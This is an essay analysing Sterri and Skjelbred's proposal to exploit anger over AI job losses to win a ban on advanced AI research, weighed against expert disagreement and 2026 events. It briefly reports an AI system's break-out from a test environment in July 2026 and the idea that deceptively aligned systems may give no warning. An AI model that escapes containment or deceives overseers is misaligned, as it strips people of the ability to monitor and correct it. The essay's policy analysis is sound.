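Michael Riegler, a professor of AI and machine learning at OsloMet, did not believe that humanity would be gone in ten years or, judging by what he had seen so far, that AI could cause an extinction event. He told Resvoll that Coxon's and Hubinger's predictions rest on weak data, and that such estimates vary widely and often come from people without expertise in the relevant fields. Specialists in the areas AI might threaten do not necessarily share the industry's scenarios. He also asked whether Coxon and Hubinger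 had enough access and knowledge to make such claims. Still, he wanted people to stay calm, not to ignore the risk.

He and Sterri disagree about how likely the danger is and whose judgement should count. He has a good point about expertise, since a virologist knows more than a programmer about how hard it is to make a deadly virus. But the virologist may know little about what future AI systems will be able to do, so neither profession can settle the question alone.

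Ole-Christoffer Granmo, who heads the AI research centre CAIR at the University of Agder, was more worried about unreliability. He said that AI had quickly become much more powerful but remained unreliable, and that systems would always be able to do unexpected things. In his view, the decisive question is how many tasks people hand over to AI, and the risk arises both when systems act on their own and when people trust them too much. This risk does not depend on hidden goals or superintelligence, and limits on use would address it. Sterri and Skjelbred instead want to stop the most advanced research. They argue that a ban on deployment alone would probably be temporary and would let dangerous research continue.

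Three interviews can't show what Norwegian researchers in general think, but they do show that informed people disagree about both the size and the source of the danger. Disagreement doesn't make the probability zero, so it doesn't by itself justify waiting until the experts agree. A minister who gives Hubinger's 10 per cent a weight of one in twenty, and assumes no risk otherwise, arrives at 0.5 per cent, just above the point where the ban in the example becomes worthwhile.

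Riegler's criticism shows how easily that result can change. If alarming estimates come from a small circle of people who influence one another, ten of them may provide little more evidence than one, and the minister might reasonably give them a weight of one in a hundred. The probability is then 0.1 per cent, and the ban is no longer worthwhile, though the testing programme still is.

Waiting makes sense if better information is likely to arrive in time and the delay does little harm. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that the information will arrive in time, because a deceptive system might give no warning, although people did notice the break-out of July 2026. Disagreement among experts is therefore a better reason to postpone a costly permanent ban than to postpone accident registers and testing, which could supply the information the experts lack.

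## What Sterri wants done, and how this changed after ChatGPT

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, Sterri wanted AI that would make workers stronger. In his later article with Skjelbred, he considers letting AI take workers' jobs, perhaps faster than it otherwise would, so that angry workers force governments to ban the most advanced research. Organised labour is central to both texts, first as something AI threatens and later as something that might stop AI.

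### From welfare to survival

Sterri's 2022 CV dates the blog post to 22 April 2022. It also lists a lecture he gave at Oxford that year, "AI, Work, and Power", whose title would also fit the post.

In the post, Sterri asks an easy question and a hard one about a world without work. The easy question is what could replace work as a source of income and meaning. For income, he cites a proposal by Sam Altman of OpenAI to tax companies and property and pay everyone a basic income. For meaning, he points to retired people, who report being happier than those still working, perhaps because nobody expects them to have a job. The hard question is how to win such arrangements when the people who would have to fight for them are losing power. He does not ask for a pause or a ban, but answers that workers should help develop AI and gain productivity and control over the means of production from it.

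By September 2023 Sterri was considering an approach, borrowed from transport planning, that would let the state halt the AI projects least useful to society. One advantage, he told the SINTEF seminar, was that the state could also prevent projects with a considerable risk of serious harm. But he expected companies to spend money on influencing the officials in charge. He still worried about who would benefit, and concluded by calling for large-scale redistribution or, failing that, state funding to make sure that machine learning benefits everyone.

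| | Blog post, April 2022 | Slides, September 2023 | Article with Skjelbred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Work, welfare and democracy | Emissions and benefit to society | Human survival |
| Urgency | Act while AI is being developed | Electricity use could soar by 2030 | Act before dangerous models exist; no date |
| Examples | Strikes, the 1917 revolution, happy pensioners | Data centres, transport planning | The Luddites, social movements, AI accidents |
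| Remedy | AI that strengthens workers | Carbon tax, subsidies, perhaps state control of the strongest models | A lasting international ban or moratorium |

It is harder to say what ChatGPT had to do with this, because neither of the later texts mentions it. The texts were also written for different occasions. SINTEF had chosen sustainability as its theme, while Sterri and Skjelbred were answering a paper about extinction. Sterri stopped writing his regular column for Dagbladet in 2021, so it can't be used to compare his views before and after ChatGPT. The three texts show that he took up human survival as a subject after 2022, but not why. None of them calls for an immediate pause.

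### Why preventing accidents might make a ban less likely

Sterri and Skjelbred judge a strategy by whether it is morally desirable and whether it works. They begin with accident prevention, their term for what most people in AI safety already do. It includes technical work on alignment and laws, such as the EU's AI Act, against risky uses. They see its appeal, since it lets societies get the benefits of AI while avoiding harm, and preventing small accidents may teach people how to prevent large ones.

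Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that the public becomes complacent when it sees no accidents. Few people will support a ban on something that has never visibly hurt anyone. If humanity needs a ban to survive, successful safety work could therefore make extinction more likely.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows when this would happen. Suppose that a ban would remove the risk completely. The total risk is then

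(1 − probability of a ban) × probability of catastrophe without one.

With a 30 per cent chance of a ban and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without one, the overall risk of catastrophe is 7 per cent. Safety work that cuts the risk without a ban to 8 per cent but also lowers the chance of a ban to 10 per cent raises the overall risk to 7.2 per cent. If the chance of a ban falls only to 20 per cent, the overall risk drops to 6.4 per cent and the safety work is worth doing. So the argument works only if accidents have a large effect on politics and safety work by itself reduces the risk fairly little. Sterri and Skjelbred find the argument "intuitively appealing" but do not try to measure either effect.

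### Waiting for an accident

Cappelen and his co-authors instead propose accident leveraging, using AI accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. This requires a warning shot, an accident serious enough to alarm the public but not so serious that recovery is impossible. Sterri and Skjelbred see an old dilemma here. Socialists have asked whether social democratic reforms pacify the working class, and opponents of animal farming have asked whether better welfare rules make a practice they want to abolish seem more acceptable.

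Their first objection is moral. Letting accidents happen makes serious harm much more likely, for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They doubt that this is permissible and note that Cappelen and his co-authors give no argument that it is.

One practical objection is that if a system malfunctions and kills a few people, the companies that profit from it can call the malfunction a technical glitch and promise to fix it. Another is that after a nearly fatal blow to humanity, it may be too late to rein in the technology. Deceptively aligned systems may also give no warning shot.

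The moral objection does not apply to a milder version of the strategy, in which campaigners try hard to prevent accidents but still use the ones that happen. Sterri and Skjelbred come close to saying this, since they point out that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will have little credibility when they try to exploit it. This version would keep safety work going, but the practical objections still apply.

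### Using the anger over lost jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred's own proposal is automation leveraging, which means using anger over jobs lost to AI to win support for the ban. They think job losses have two advantages over accidents: they are likely to come, and they are hard to dismiss as a glitch.

The argument depends on how quickly AI replaces people. If it happens quickly, many are out of work while they look for new jobs, and others for longer while they retrain. Some may give up, since AI might take the new job before they have learned to do it. The two authors call this "anticipatory helplessness". They expect widespread anger, as when the Luddites rose against machines in the early nineteenth century. If the losses come slowly, new jobs have time to appear and politicians can calm discontent with small concessions. Workers who lose their jobs one by one may also blame themselves for not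 having learned the right skills.

A rough calculation supports them on this point. The share of the workforce unemployed because of automation is roughly the share that loses its jobs to automation each year multiplied by the average number of years people take to find new ones. Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of all jobs. If the losses are spread over twenty years and people take six months to find new work, 0.5 per cent of the workforce is unemployed at any time. If the same losses happen over two years, and people take a year to find new work because so many are looking at once, the figure is 10 per cent, which would look like a crisis.

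Unions would then lead the campaign. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that employers' organisations and small-business owners, who have money to lose, will also support it. They think labour movements can coordinate across borders better than a small elite of AI safety organisations can. Governments would freeze AI at a level where it could not threaten more jobs, which would also protect humanity from extinction. Workers would not need to believe in the existential risk, or even to have heard of it, to support the freeze.

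The authors argue that in the short run it might make sense to speed up automation and to oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI, and a universal basic income, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". In 2022 Sterri had treated a basic income as part of the solution.

The article is also in tension with the main argument of the blog post, where Sterri held that workers lose their power as AI replaces them. In the article, replacement is supposed to mobilise them. Both can be true if workers act while they are frightened but still needed, because a strike by people whom a company has already replaced does it no harm. Sterri and Skjelbred allow for this when they say that the expectation of widespread automation may be enough to mobilise workers. But they do not discuss how long workers would be frightened enough to act and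 still have enough power.

Another problem is that people who are angry about AI may not direct their anger at research. A translator who has lost her job to AI may want compensation, retraining or a ban on AI translation, but it is not obvious why she would care about research into the next model. The authors leave it to organisers to direct the anger towards research, though they consider a ban on deployment alone inadequate.

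They qualify their proposal substantially. They accept temporary moratoria, prefer reliable alignment to a ban, and call strategies of this kind "at the very least, ethically dubious". They also imagine the AI safety community almost as a single agent whose members all follow the plan. In practice, some members would have to hasten automation while others joined the unions in fighting it. The plan would fail if the public found out, and publishing it in a journal can't have made it easier to keep secret. They call it "an open question" whether the community could keep the public from finding out.

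### Three objections

The first objection is that the strategy harms workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that people generally accept harm from automation, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. A common view in business ethics is that a firm may replace workers with machines when this is profitable, as long as it treats them properly, for instance by giving notice. Sterri and Skjelbred consider deliberately exploiting accidents worse, and closer to terrorism.

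They are probably right about the comparison, but the reply does not justify the strategy. A firm that automates its warehouse does not need its former employees to suffer. It would lose nothing if they all found better jobs the next day, but the strategy would fail. The strategy also calls for opposing the benefits and taxes that could share the gains, and for stopping development before all of those gains arrive. The usual defence of automation therefore justifies much less of the strategy than they suggest.

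The second objection is that mass unemployment could increase the risk of catastrophe. Sterri and Skjelbred name nuclear war and engineered pandemics as dangers. They add that unemployed people with advanced skills might be more willing to misuse AI, and that economic collapse might bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to agree on.

They argue against slowing automation down instead, because no coalition will form before workers face a clear threat and because a ban on deployment alone would not stop dangerous research. Neither reason makes an authoritarian backlash less likely. They concede that there must be enough automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos. They say this balance may not be hard to find for now, because businesses had been slow to adopt AI when they wrote. But the balance also depends on how much unemployment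 a democracy will tolerate, which nobody can know in advance, and campaigners who help to start a crisis will not control how it ends.

Sterri himself stated this objection best in 2022, when he warned that unemployed people might lose faith in the system or scapegoat immigrants and foreign powers instead of uniting around their interests. Blaming foreign powers would be especially damaging, since a worldwide ban requires rival states to trust one another.

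The third objection is that the backlash will come too late, because a laboratory can build a dangerous model long before businesses have reorganised themselves around the previous one. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors' demand for products that sell might bring rapid automation before such a model is built.

This may be the weakest of their replies. Investors act on the profits they expect, sometimes years in advance. Mímir Kristjánsson, a member of parliament for the left-wing party Rødt, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that investment in AI will reach nearly 10 trillion kroner in 2026. In *Kappløpet mot apokalypsen* ("The race towards the apocalypse"), Kristjánsson (2026) calls this investment a bubble that will burst if the companies slow down. If he is right, companies can attract large investments well before they make a profit, but that money can also disappear suddenly, as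 Sterri and Skjelbred would expect.

AI companies can also use their models themselves before other businesses do. In November, Wold (2026) pointed out in *Trygg KI* ("Safe AI") that a leading AI company says AI now speeds up its development so much that the company has crossed its own safety threshold. Automating AI research puts few people out of work, but it could bring the dangerous models closer. The order of events the authors rely on is therefore far from certain.

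### What 2026 adds

The article was out by mid-January 2026, so the events of that year test two of its premises.

Accidents are a poor basis for a ban. The July break-out from OpenAI's test environment was at least a near accident, and Cappelen and his co-authors think campaigners can use near accidents. That autumn, heads of leading laboratories called for slower development but not for a ban, and no ban followed. Kristjánsson found it striking that the warnings from Anthropic's own people had no consequences. He wrote that if someone believes his work has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, the only sensible thing is to stop. He saw no sign that the American companies would even slow down, because they are racing one another and their Chinese competitors.

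This fits Sterri and Skjelbred's view that warnings do not create enough political force. It does not show that a worse accident would also fail to create it, since the July incident caused far less harm than might turn the public against AI. The calls from the laboratories complicate the article's closing claim that safety measures will probably not come from rational deliberation about risk alone, because some of the most powerful people in the industry moved partway towards such measures without a workers' revolt.

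The other premise is that AI will cause a sudden shock to employment. Sterri and Skjelbred wrote that automation was arguably already underway, citing *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a working paper by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues on AI's recent effects on employment. CFG, a think tank, also finds early signs of disruption across industries, but stresses the uncertainty about how far, how fast and how widely automation will reshape the workforce. In an interview published in April 2026, Eirik Mofoss of Langsikt told ANE that AI was already reshaping software engineering and legal work, and that automation was moving from single tasks to whole workflows.

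None of this amounts to the shock the strategy needs. Programmers and lawyers whose work is changing are not yet unemployed, and the authors expect gradual disruption, reaching one profession after another, to divide workers. Even large job losses would not be enough by themselves. They would have to come at about the same time in many countries, and workers would have to blame AI rather than high interest rates or a bad manager.

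Kristjánsson's party is a natural partner for a campaign against job losses, and he opens his column by telling readers to forget the doomsday prophecies because AI is already doing harm. This supports the idea that economic arguments can reach people whom talk of extinction does not. Mofoss, another possible ally, thinks resistance alone is not a viable strategy for Nordic unions. He wants them to negotiate over how employers introduce AI and share the gains, and over how people who lose their jobs get support. He sees the long Nordic tradition of cooperation between unions, employers and the state as an advantage, but it is an obstacle to Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy because these negotiations produce the small concessions that keep people from revolting. People in a country with strong unions and generous unemployment benefits may not be angry enough to lead the campaign, even though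 they have the organisation to do it.

### Policy in Norway

In 2023, Langsikt, then called Senter for langsiktig politikk, asked the government to clarify when developers are liable for accidents and misuse, and to spend part of a planned billion kroner for AI research on safety and on understanding how models work. It wanted an official commission on what AI means for national security. It also wanted Norway to appoint a global ambassador for AI and take part in negotiations on regulating the most powerful models. The proposals it mentioned included joint research modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and enforcement like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such an agency could one day enforce a moratorium, but Langsikt did not ask for one, and it has never made a ban its programme in its main policy texts.

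The Ten AI Commandments are even further from a ban. They are broad principles written by an expert group, and the full version adds 44 policy recommendations. ANE does not name the group's members, so its text gives no basis for attributing any of this to Sterri. In ANE's summary, the group wants leading Norwegian research communities, a competitive private sector driven by AI, and more AI in public services. Mofoss explains the thinking behind the commandments by saying that technological development is "happening whether we like it or not", an assumption that a ban would have to prove wrong. The first commandment is closer to Sterri's views, at least those he held in 2022. It calls for changes to welfare, taxes and ownership so that everyone shares in the benefits. But under the strategy in his article, such reforms could come too early, since they would make job losses easier to bear.

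By the autumn of 2026, the Norwegian government was planning a strategy for AI safety, and others were calling for a national safety institute. Rognsvåg (2026), in *Trump døper KI om til SI* ("Trump renames AI as SI"), reported that Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre found common ground on AI with Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September. Sterri's three texts predate these plans. In the terms of his article, a safety institute would mostly do accident prevention, which risks reassuring the public. But an institute that publishes its findings could also alarm people without anyone losing a job first. Sterri's own think tank noted in 2023 that companies build the most powerful models in other countries, so Norway could not impose the ban he and Skjelbred have in mind.
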